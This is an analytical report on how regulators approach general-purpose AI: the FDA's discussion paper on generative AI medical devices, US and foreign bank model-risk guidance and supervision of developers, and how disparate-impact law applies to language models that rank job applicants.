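The paper starts with a grid for rating the risk of each generative function. One axis is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level it only provides information, such as a cardiovascular risk score. At higher levels it directs someone to act, then acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally acts alone. The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

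Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples of risk levels. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the software produces only words. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision is lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without supervision.

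A disclaimer would not help much. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports the FDA's view that output directing a patient to act may be no less directive when it adds "talk to your doctor". The agency is also considering conversations that move from general information to instructions. It sees harm in software sending either too many or too few patients to urgent care, so a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would be a bad device even though it never missed a heart attack.

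Adjusting long-acting insulin is another of the high-risk examples, and it is very close to what UpDoc does. UpDoc needed no clinical study because fixed rules choose the dose. If a language model chose it, the grid would suggest requiring much stronger evidence.

Covington observes that the FDA doesn't say what evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to Classes I to III. The agency also doesn't say which generative functions are devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them and clarify that they don't apply to software outside the legal definition of a device.

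### Examining a device like a doctor

No test can cover every question a patient might ask. But medical boards don't test doctors on every case they might meet either. They examine a sample of knowledge and skills, and new doctors then practise under supervision. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" review for devices, starting with benchmarking, which means running the finished product through large sets of test cases away from patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which the maker and the FDA would choose according to the device's purpose and risk:

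| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Does it send people for care soon enough, but not needlessly? |
| Staying within scope | Does it resist manipulation and drift, without refusing legitimate questions? |
| Handling uncertainty | Does it avoid false confidence and defer to a clinician when it should? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it follow current guidelines and catch drug interactions? |
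| Gathering information | Does it ask follow-up questions before settling on a diagnosis? |
| Working with numbers | Does it calculate doses correctly and notice implausible values? |
| Communication | Can patients understand it, and does it avoid pressuring them? |
| Reliability | Does it give consistent answers when testers repeat or rephrase a question? |
| Performance across groups | Does it work for different dialects, accents and levels of literacy? |
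| Acting as an agent | Does it plan safely, notice tool errors and stop for human approval before irreversible steps? |

The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms. The least demanding is to run the device on records of past patients. In a "shadow deployment", the device runs in a working clinic, but staff never see its output. Trained actors can play patients, or clinicians can judge the device's answers on real cases. The most demanding form is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial. The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study.

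This approach is sensible for open-ended input because it tests the behaviours that matter in a conversation, such as asking another question before reassuring someone, which a single accuracy figure would not measure. If makers used shared benchmarks, the FDA could also compare products directly.

However, a good score on a sample of questions is weaker evidence about other questions for a language model than for a doctor, partly because human abilities tend to go together. A doctor who can manage a difficult case can usually manage an easy one, but language models are less predictable. In the experiment by Weissman and colleagues, for example, both models broke the rules less often in the emergency scenario meant to be harder. The FDA also acknowledges that the test cases in public benchmarks may already be in a model's training data.

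Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. Lenz's more serious objection is that a pass mark should come from the device's design requirements, and the FDA doesn't discuss how to write those for software whose outputs vary. An insulin calculator might be required never to change a dose by more than 20%, but it is hard to think of an equivalent requirement for giving good advice about chest pain.

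The FDA's tentative answer is to compare the device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a "median clinician in practice". A device with the same average accuracy as a median clinician could still do more harm, because it may repeat one mistake with every user who describes a symptom in a certain way, while a doctor's mistakes affect only their own patients. A fair comparison would therefore have to include the worst errors as well as average accuracy.

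Competency review also doesn't really evaluate a device that accepts any question. One of the ten elements is staying within scope, so the maker still has to define that scope. That could work for the hospital tool that suggests diagnoses to emergency doctors, but it helps less with a general chatbot, whose appeal is that its scope has almost no limits.

### Less proof before release, more monitoring after

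The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after release. This may be the paper's most consequential idea. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks periodically, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for gradual decline.

If a device gets through *n* independent test cases without a dangerous error, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of such errors is below about 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean cases support a claim of fewer than one dangerous error in 1,000, assuming the test cases resemble what patients really ask. At a million conversations a week, that could still mean almost 1,000 dangerous errors every week. Finding rarer failures before release soon becomes expensive, especially if clinicians have to grade every answer. The FDA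 seems open to having another language model grade the answers, provided that it is as independent of the device maker and the model developer as a human expert would have to be.

Innolitics strongly favours accepting less study before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release tests only one version of the model in one population and may bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells services to companies that make these devices, which may bias its view, but its point about unpredictable failures is sound.

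Monitoring finds a failure only after patients have encountered it, and sometimes misses it even then. If a chatbot tells someone with a heart attack to rest at home, the conversation may look reasonable to a reviewer who never learns what happened next. Monitoring also depends on companies doing it properly. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's focus on monitoring but told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well.

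Lenz doubts that the FDA would make the trade. Earlier guidance already allowed data collected after release to settle some doubts about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. New monitoring duties might also require new legal powers. However, the FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale in its TEMPO pilot, which exempts participating companies from authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

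### The model behind the device

All of this would apply to the finished product. In a passage that Innolitics quotes, the FDA says the thing to evaluate is the device as users will encounter it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". Testing the whole device makes sense because the instructions, filters and reference material around a model can change its answers a great deal. But it leaves the device maker responsible for all the proof, and the maker may know little about how the model works.

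The FDA's proposed remedy is a voluntary "foundation model device master file". A model developer would send the agency confidential information about its model, such as its design, the sources of its training data, known failures in health care and any commitment to give notice of updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications, with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea in MedTech Dive to an existing arrangement for drugs, in which the maker of a gel capsule can show the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company.

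A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe. The file might not help the maker design a safer product either. Hall Render notes that developers could give the information to the FDA without disclosing it to each device maker, so an FDA reviewer might learn about a weakness in the model that the device maker doesn't know about.

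Updates are a bigger problem, since a model is likely to change far more often than a capsule recipe. The FDA explains in its letter to UpDoc that it is illegal to sell a device after a significant change without the required submission. The letter makes no exception for changes made by a supplier. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is asking how device makers should detect such changes and which changes would need FDA permission first.

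A device maker can partly protect itself by negotiating a contract that requires notice of updates and keeps a particular version available, or by rerunning its tests every night to catch an unannounced change, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. But a small company may lack the bargaining power to get such a contract, and a nightly test detects a change only after it has reached patients. A change plan is also a poor fit. UpDoc could promise that every test would pass because its dosing rules are deterministic, but no company can honestly promise that about the free-text answers of a model it hasn't seen yet.

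Developers have little reason to file voluntarily. The FDA acknowledges this when it asks what would make the files useful given developers' "limited incentive to disclose". A developer that filed would reveal its trade secrets and known failures to a regulator that currently has no authority over it, in return for sales to device makers, which may be a small part of its business. Innolitics is more hopeful and thinks developers could use disclosure to attract device makers.

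*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies held responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers of the tools are best placed to evaluate them. If a device is built on another company's model, that argument applies to both companies, but the device maker may be unable to evaluate the model it bought.

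The FDA might be able to encourage model developers to file information about their models without regulating them directly. If it demanded more evidence for devices built on undisclosed models, device makers would have a reason to choose suppliers that file. The burden would fall first on companies whose supplier refused, and some might decide it was easier to disclaim any medical purpose and sell a general chatbot instead.

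## What bank supervisors count as a model, and whether they can reach its developer

US bank supervisors wrote their main guidance on checking models long before banks had chatbots. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. Banks were already using models to approve loans, value investments and work out how much capital to hold, and decisions based on a bad model could cost them a lot of money.

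The supervisors saw two main ways a model could cause harm. It may contain mistakes, or a bank may use a sound model for something its developers did not design it for. A bank that uses a general-purpose model to assess borrowers is close to the second situation, because the developer did not design the model for a particular task.

### What counted as a model in 2011

The 2011 guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". This definition clearly covers credit scoring. The inputs can be qualitative, even an expert's opinion, as long as the output is quantitative.

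The definition is harder to apply to a language model that drafts credit decisions. The model's method is quantitative, since it calculates a probability for each possible next word, but its output is prose. The definition applies if the bank asks for an applicant's probability of default, because the answer is a quantitative estimate, but probably not if the bank asks only for a summary of the applicant's file. A draft that recommends "decline" and gives reasons could fall inside or outside the definition, since it resembles a credit score with a cut-off but is also a piece of writing. This uncertainty mattered less because a footnote advised banks to apply a rigorous control process to qualitative methods outside the definition as well.

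### Validating a model the bank can't see into

Under the 2011 guidance, validating a model means evaluating its design, comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitoring it in use. Validators should generally have no part in building or using the model and no stake in the result. A bank that rents its language model over the internet may have neither the training data nor the weights, the numbers the model learned in training.

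The design check, which the supervisors call "conceptual soundness", is the hardest to do for the language model. For a credit score, a validator can read why the developers chose certain facts about borrowers, check the mathematics, and ask whether the people in the training data resemble the bank's own customers. Nobody chose a list of variables for the language model, and the bank doesn't know what text the developer used, so it can't judge whether that text represents its borrowers fairly.

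The bank can still do one part of the design check, sensitivity analysis, in which the validator makes small changes to the inputs and looks for unexpectedly large changes in the output. The bank can raise an applicant's income by $500, put the payslips after the bank statements, or replace "laid off" with "between jobs", and see whether the draft decision changes. It can also submit the same file 20 times, a test in which an ordinary credit score would be the same every time. If the model approves the loan 17 times and refuses it three times, the bank has found a serious problem without knowing anything about the model's design.

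Comparing outputs with outcomes doesn't require access to the weights either. The bank can give the model the original files for loans it made several years ago and see whether the model would have refused the borrowers who later defaulted. But the guidance calls for testing on a period that the developers did not use to build the model, and the bank can't be sure that the years it tests meet that condition. For example, the training text of a model trained on material up to 2025 covers the pandemic. If the model advises against a loan to a restaurant owner who applied in 2019, it may be using information that no lender had at the time, so the test would overstate how well it judges new applicants.

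The bank could avoid this by testing only on loans made after the model's training ended, but defaults can take years to appear, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. For models with long forecast horizons, the guidance recommends "early warning" measures that begin soon after launch. Here the bank might count payments missed in the first few months.

The bank can't check some of the model's outputs against outcomes. It never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which is also a problem for credit scores. There is also no later outcome to check the model's written reasons against. The model may be right about a borrower but give a reason that played no part in its answer, which matters legally when the bank has to tell applicants why it refused them.

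As part of monitoring, the supervisors want banks to ensure that only approved people can change a model's code and to log every change. A bank can't do this for a model that its supplier updates at will, unless the contract guarantees a fixed version. It can still run its old credit score alongside the language model, investigate disagreements, and count how often loan officers change the drafts. Under the guidance, a high rate of such overrides is a sign that the model may need revision. A low rate may mean that the drafts are good or that the officers have stopped reading them. The bank could find out which by including a few drafts with deliberate mistakes.

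The underlying principle is "effective challenge", in which objective and informed people criticise the model and have enough influence to get it changed. A bank's validators can't change a supplier's model, so they can only get the bank to rewrite the model's instructions, limit its use or buy a different one. The 2011 guidance also warns against relying solely on information from the developer to judge a model's quality, but the supplier may be the only source of information about its model's training data.

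The 2011 guidance did tell banks what to do with a model they couldn't fully validate. The bank should tell users and senior managers about the gap and add other controls. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model or allow it only "under very tight constraints" until they were fixed. Applied strictly, the guidance might have kept language models out of most important credit decisions, even where they would have improved on the existing method.

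### The replacement of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-13, announces the same new text as the Federal Reserve's letter SR 26-2. The OCC also withdrew several older documents, including its 1997 advice on examining credit scoring models. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), by a law firm, compares the old and new versions. These are the main differences:

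| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates | Only "complex" methods; excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Size of bank | No threshold at first; the FDIC set one of $1 billion in assets in 2017 | Mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets |
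| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Suppliers' models | Obtain evidence about development, validate independently and plan for disruption | Understand the model, monitor it and compare results with outcomes |
| Departing from the guidance | Formally non-binding, but the text referred to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

Both the $1 billion and the $30 billion thresholds have exceptions for smaller banks with significant or complex model use.

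The agencies say they excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that plan and take actions with software tools) because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". This reason has some merit. Much of the 2011 method fits a rented language model badly, and requiring banks to document such a model's conceptual soundness might have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety. But rapid change is a better reason for the agencies to update their advice often than to give none.

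The exclusion also depends on the technology, regardless of how the bank uses it. A bank that replaces its credit score with a language model therefore moves outside the guidance, even though the new method is harder to test.

Many real systems will combine the two. For example, a language model might read an applicant's payslips and enter the income figure into an ordinary credit score. The guidance still covers the score, and the Federal Reserve describes critically assessing the inputs as part of model testing, so a careful validator would check how often the language model misreads a payslip. UpDoc, the insulin app, is also vulnerable to this kind of input error.

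In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It isn't clear whether they have done so. The exclusion remained in mid-September, when PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) still described generative AI as outside the federal guidance. Campbell's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI.

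### The OCC's questions for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with Bulletin 2026-54, announced on its page *Super Intelligence* (2026). The name comes from an executive order issued that autumn, after which federal agencies began to use "super intelligence" for what they had called artificial intelligence, not for superhuman AI.

The bulletin introduces a framework for the officials who examine banks. The OCC says that the April guidance still applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is mainly relevant to generative or agentic models. It lists credit decisions among their uses. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a human reviewed and approved it.

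The framework starts with the system's purpose. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may document what a system should and should not do, who can use it, what data it can access, what actions it can take and when a person must review its work. For the credit tool, the bank might write that the model drafts decisions on personal loans but cannot send letters to applicants or release money. This approach is sensible for a general-purpose model because the bank knows the specific purpose it uses the model for, even though the model has no single purpose of its own.

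The OCC says that how a bank classifies the risk of each use may depend on the consequences of failure, how much control the system has and how closely people oversee it, and not on how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This is a better approach than excluding systems by type of technology, as the April guidance does.

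A refusal based on the credit tool's draft can seriously affect the applicant, and the model's real reasons are hard to establish, which suggests stricter controls. But a loan officer approves every draft, which suggests lighter ones. The framework calls this "human-in-the-loop" control, as opposed to "human-on-the-loop", where someone monitors the system and can intervene. It also rightly considers the volume of work. An officer who approves 200 drafts in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and may do little more than click a button.

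The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, and it adapts the older principles of model risk management. Those principles "may be instructive", according to Morrison Foerster's summary, but a bank can adjust the scope, frequency and independence of its checks for models that give varying answers, change quickly or come from outside suppliers. The framework therefore acknowledges most of the problems with validating a rented language model but doesn't solve them. Its advice on monitoring is more useful because it suggests looking for rare events that could cause serious harm as well as measuring average performance.

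The framework has even less formal force than the April guidance. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it sets no supervisory expectations and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners may use it but should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Still, a bank that knows what examiners may ask has good reason to prepare answers, and examiners could come to treat the framework almost as law, as they did the 2011 guidance.

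### What the states added

Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the state supervisors' umbrella group had already published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September 2026. Unlike the federal model guidance, this material covers generative AI.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, mostly small ones. The agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), reports in its *Annual Report 2025* that these 3,472 banks hold over $8.38 trillion in assets, about a third of the industry's total. They average roughly $2.4 billion each, far below the $30 billion at which the federal guidance becomes most relevant. The state material therefore matters most for banks that the federal guidance largely leaves out, both because of their size and because of their use of generative AI. These banks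 also have a federal supervisor, so their state and federal examiners may ask them different questions.

*State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by November the states were making AI part of routine supervision and setting expectations for how banks and other financial companies document their use of it. State attorneys general also wanted Congress to act. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance during the year.

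### Does exclusion leave banks free to do as they like?

The supervisors promised not to criticise banks for failing to comply with the April guidance. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI, so that promise doesn't protect banks that use it, and they can't infer from the guidance that they may use it however they want.

The text still lets supervisors act against unsafe practices and breaches of law, and it says that a bank's ordinary risk management should determine the controls on any tool outside the guidance. Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative and agentic models are still subject to the general expectations for risk management. Stanley (2026) takes the same view in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks examiners already have some of the tools they need, as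 he writes in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*.

The most important of these tools is a federal supervisor's power under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act to order a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice and, in serious cases, to fine it. Safety standards issued under the same Act call for prudent lending, which includes considering a borrower's financial condition and ability to repay. If a bank let an untested language model approve large loans, its supervisor could object on these grounds even without guidance on AI.

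A bank also remains fully responsible for operating safely and obeying the law when it hires another company, as the three federal agencies explained in joint guidance from 2023. They advised banks to investigate a supplier before signing a contract, negotiate access to information and audits, monitor performance and plan for the end of the relationship. The guidance isn't binding either, but it describes what a careful bank would do with a rented model. Fair lending law and the duty to give refused applicants reasons also apply, whatever technology the bank uses.

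Banks can get practical help from a risk management framework for financial companies, adapted from the general AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). It includes a questionnaire about how far a company has adopted AI and a matrix that matches risks with controls. Financial executives and regulators helped develop it, and the Treasury Department planned to release it in February 2026.

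So banks are still supervised despite the exclusion, but supervisors have less specific guidance to cite before something goes badly wrong. With detailed guidance, an examiner could ask for a missing validation report, whereas an examiner relying on a general duty of safety has to show that the lack of testing is unsafe. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers themselves will have to resolve many of the concerns about AI. A large bank with a validation department can probably do that, but a small one may just trust its supplier.

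These duties also protect the bank much more than the applicant. The 2011 guidance defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", including damage to the bank's reputation, while the 2026 version refers to "adverse financial consequences". The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists a final rule, issued ten days before the new guidance, that prohibits regulators from using reputation risk. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC had proposed limiting "unsafe or unsound" practices largely to those that threaten material financial harm to a bank or losses to the deposit insurance fund.

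If the language model wrongly refuses 500 people who would have repaid their loans, the bank loses some interest, but no loan goes bad and its capital is safe. Its default records may even look better. A supervisor concerned only with the bank's finances has little reason to investigate.

### How Britain, Canada and Singapore cover generative AI

Other supervisors have chosen wider definitions. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, has applied its principles for model risk management since May 2024. The PRA's definition of a model is close to the American one of 2011, but it expressly includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it covers a language model that writes a draft credit decision in prose. The principles apply to banks, mostly larger ones, that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

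Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published a revised guideline on model risk in September 2025 that takes effect on May 1, 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods that process data to generate "results", without requiring those results to be numbers. The guideline covers all federally regulated financial institutions, regardless of size, and allows for differences in risk and complexity.

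The Monetary Authority of Singapore went further in November 2025, when it opened a consultation on proposed AI risk management guidelines that specifically include generative AI and AI agents. Financial institutions would identify where they use AI, assess how important each use is and apply controls throughout its life.

The supervisors expect institutions to follow these documents, though they are not statutes. Unlike the American agencies, the supervisors don't promise to overlook non-compliance. The documents also show that the American agencies didn't have to exclude AI on the grounds that it changes quickly, since a supervisor can cover generative AI with broad principles and let banks adapt the details.

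A wider definition doesn't make validation easier. The PRA expects a bank to satisfy itself that a supplier's model meets the same standards as the bank's own models. A British bank using a supplier's language model has the same difficulty as an American one, because neither has the training data. It can test the model from the outside, limit its use and keep a person in charge of decisions. If the supervisor wanted full evidence of conceptual soundness, the bank might have to stop using the model.

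### Can a supervisor examine the developer?

All of these rules and guidelines put the duties on banks. If a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic holds the missing evidence, a supervisor might prefer to ask that company directly.

In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 gives bank supervisors one way to reach a model's developer. When a bank hires another company to perform certain services, the bank's federal supervisor can regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. Congress was thinking of companies that sorted cheques and calculated interest, but the Act's list of services also includes "statistical, or similar functions". Assessing loan applications with a language model could plausibly qualify.

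Supervisors have used the Act to examine large technology suppliers. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia that supported its cloud business. There is no public list of companies designated under the Act, and examination reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether examiners have visited a model developer.

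The Act covers only the service performed for the bank. Examiners could reasonably ask how a developer protects the bank's data, keeps the service running and tells customers about updates. It would be harder to argue that the Act lets them inspect how the developer trained a general-purpose model before the bank was a customer. If the bank buys a lending tool from a software company that rents the model, the bank has no contract with the developer, and the supervisor's authority over the developer is less certain.

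The EU's rules are more explicit. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks must keep a register of their contracts for digital services and include certain terms in them. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must include rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the bank must have an exit plan. This gives a bank a legal reason to insist on terms that a developer might otherwise refuse.

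DORA also lets European authorities designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. The authorities consider how many important financial institutions depend on a supplier, what those institutions use it for and how easily they could replace it. The overseers can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. If a supplier doesn't cooperate with an information request or inspection, they can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

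The EU's first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, contained 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the EU designated them because financial institutions depend on their digital infrastructure. Banks often rent other companies' models through these cloud services, so an overseer can examine the cloud company that delivers a model to a bank while having no direct authority over the company that trained it.

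Britain's system for "critical third parties" is similar. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Financial regulators can then make rules for the supplier's services to the sector, investigate it and give it directions. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any company and urged it to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026.

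Designating a model developer would not necessarily help the loan applicant. The EU and British systems mainly address disruption, such as a cyberattack or a failure that leaves many banks without a service. A model that stays online but misjudges a certain kind of borrower at 50 banks would not look like that kind of disruption. The April guidance in the United States recognises that models with common data or methods can go wrong together. But it asks each bank to consider only its own models, and no bank can see what the same model is doing at the other 49.

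For now, a bank relies mainly on its contract with a developer to get information. A bank with a trillion dollars in assets may be able to negotiate a fixed model version, advance notice of changes and answers to its validators' questions, but one with $2 billion will usually have to accept the standard terms.

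## Proving discrimination when a language model ranks people

Anti-discrimination law protects applicants, whereas a bank supervisor has little reason to care about good borrowers whom a model wrongly refuses. In employment, the main federal statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress wrote it when employers screened people with paper tests and interviews, but its wording covers a general-purpose model that ranks CVs. Proving discrimination is harder than showing that the statute applies, and the federal government has largely stopped bringing one important kind of case.

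### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Under Title VII, an applicant can establish a violation by showing that the trait was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also contributed. An employer that tells a model to prefer men commits disparate treatment.

A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent. The rule comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Court unanimously held that such practices are illegal unless they relate to job performance, even if the employer means no harm, according to the legal reference site FindLaw.

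Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with a less unequal effect, which the employer refuses to adopt.

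Some results from language models don't fit neatly into either disparate treatment or disparate impact. Suppose a model gives a CV a lower score when a tester changes only the name, from Greg to Jamal. Race, or what the name suggests about it, has changed the outcome, which looks like disparate treatment. But nobody at the employer chose that result or knew about it, and the law is unsettled on whether a model's behaviour can count as the employer's motive. An employer that learns of the problem and keeps using the tool probably has a much weaker defence.

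### Why the model's general purpose doesn't matter

Title VII applies to an "employment practice", whatever technology the employer uses. According to the official *Questions & Answers*, the federal agencies' guidelines on hiring tests cover every selection procedure, including interviews and the review of experience described on application forms. A model that ranks CVs does this kind of review.

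Device law depends on what the maker intended, so a disclaimer can help a developer. Employment discrimination law depends instead on how the employer uses the model, and the job determines the purpose that the model itself lacks. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII.

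Under the statute, applicants normally have to show which practice caused the unequal effect. But if they can show that the parts of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", a court may treat the whole process as one practice. That should help applicants ranked by a language model, since even its developer may be unable to say which line of a CV lowered the score.

### Measuring an unequal effect

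Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the hiring tool advances 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The women's selection rate (42%) is 0.70 times the men's (60%).

The usual benchmark is the four-fifths guideline, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Federal enforcers will generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The tool would have had to advance 48 women to meet the guideline.

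A ratio says nothing about luck, so experts also calculate a z-score. This is the difference between the two rates divided by the amount by which chance alone would typically make them differ. The overall selection rate is 102 out of 200, or 0.51, so:

z = (0.60 − 0.42) / √(0.51 × 0.49 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.5

If the tool were equally likely to advance a man or a woman, a gap at least this large would appear only about 1% of the time. Courts often look for a z-score of at least two or three.

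The two measures can give conflicting results. If the tool advances six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold, but the z-score is only 0.9 and the gap could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and rates of 60% and 57%, the ratio is 0.95, well above the threshold, but the z-score is above 4. The Guidelines allow a smaller difference to count if it is significant both statistically and in practice.

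### The ratio belongs to a configuration

With a written test, the questions stay the same until someone writes new ones. A hiring tool built on a language model can change overnight. Suppose the software company's instructions originally told the model to prefer an unbroken work history. The company then tells it to ignore gaps, and later the developer updates the model. With the same 200 CVs, the results might be:

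| Instruction | Model version | Men advanced | Women advanced | Ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer unbroken work history | Original | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| Ignore gaps | Original | 58 | 53 | 0.91 | 0.7 |
| Ignore gaps | Updated | 62 | 46 | 0.74 | 2.3 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a model can't pass or fail the four-fifths guideline in general. The ratio describes one version of the model with one set of instructions, for one job and one pool of applicants.

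The result also depends on how many people the employer wants to see. Assume the men's and women's scores in the first row follow bell curves of the same width, with the women's centered slightly lower. If the employer raises the cut-off so that only ten men advance, about four women will. The ratio falls from 0.70 to roughly 0.4, which makes the disparity look worse, although no score has changed. The z-score also falls, to about 1.7, which makes the disparity harder to prove.

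### What audits of language models have found

Most researchers who test language models for discrimination borrow the correspondence audit from labour economics, where researchers send employers matching applications under different names. Testing a language model this way costs little, so the samples can be very large.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men, but scored Black men lower. An and colleagues estimate that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

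In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger gaps. Earlier work suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove bias, but when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. Where gaps appeared, they consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

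Researchers at Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software, used real applicants instead of swapped names. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares Eightfold's specialised model with general-purpose ones on roughly 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs. For race, the lowest selection ratio was 0.957 for Eightfold's model and at most 0.809 for the general-purpose models. For race and sex combined, the figures were 0.906 and at most 0.773, so the general-purpose models fell below the four-fifths threshold. Eightfold has a commercial interest in this result, and applicants are suing it over its own tool.

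A model can also look fair because it barely evaluates anyone. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tests eight AI platforms for competence as well as bias, and finds that some that appeared unbiased were mostly matching keywords. A tool that picked CVs at random would score even better on fairness but would be useless to employers.

### Why the results conflict

Swapping the names on otherwise identical CVs isolates the effect of the name. It can't detect a neutral preference that puts more women than men at a disadvantage, such as one for unbroken work histories, because both versions of the CV have the same gap. A comparison of real applicants includes such effects, but also differences in qualifications between the groups who happened to apply.

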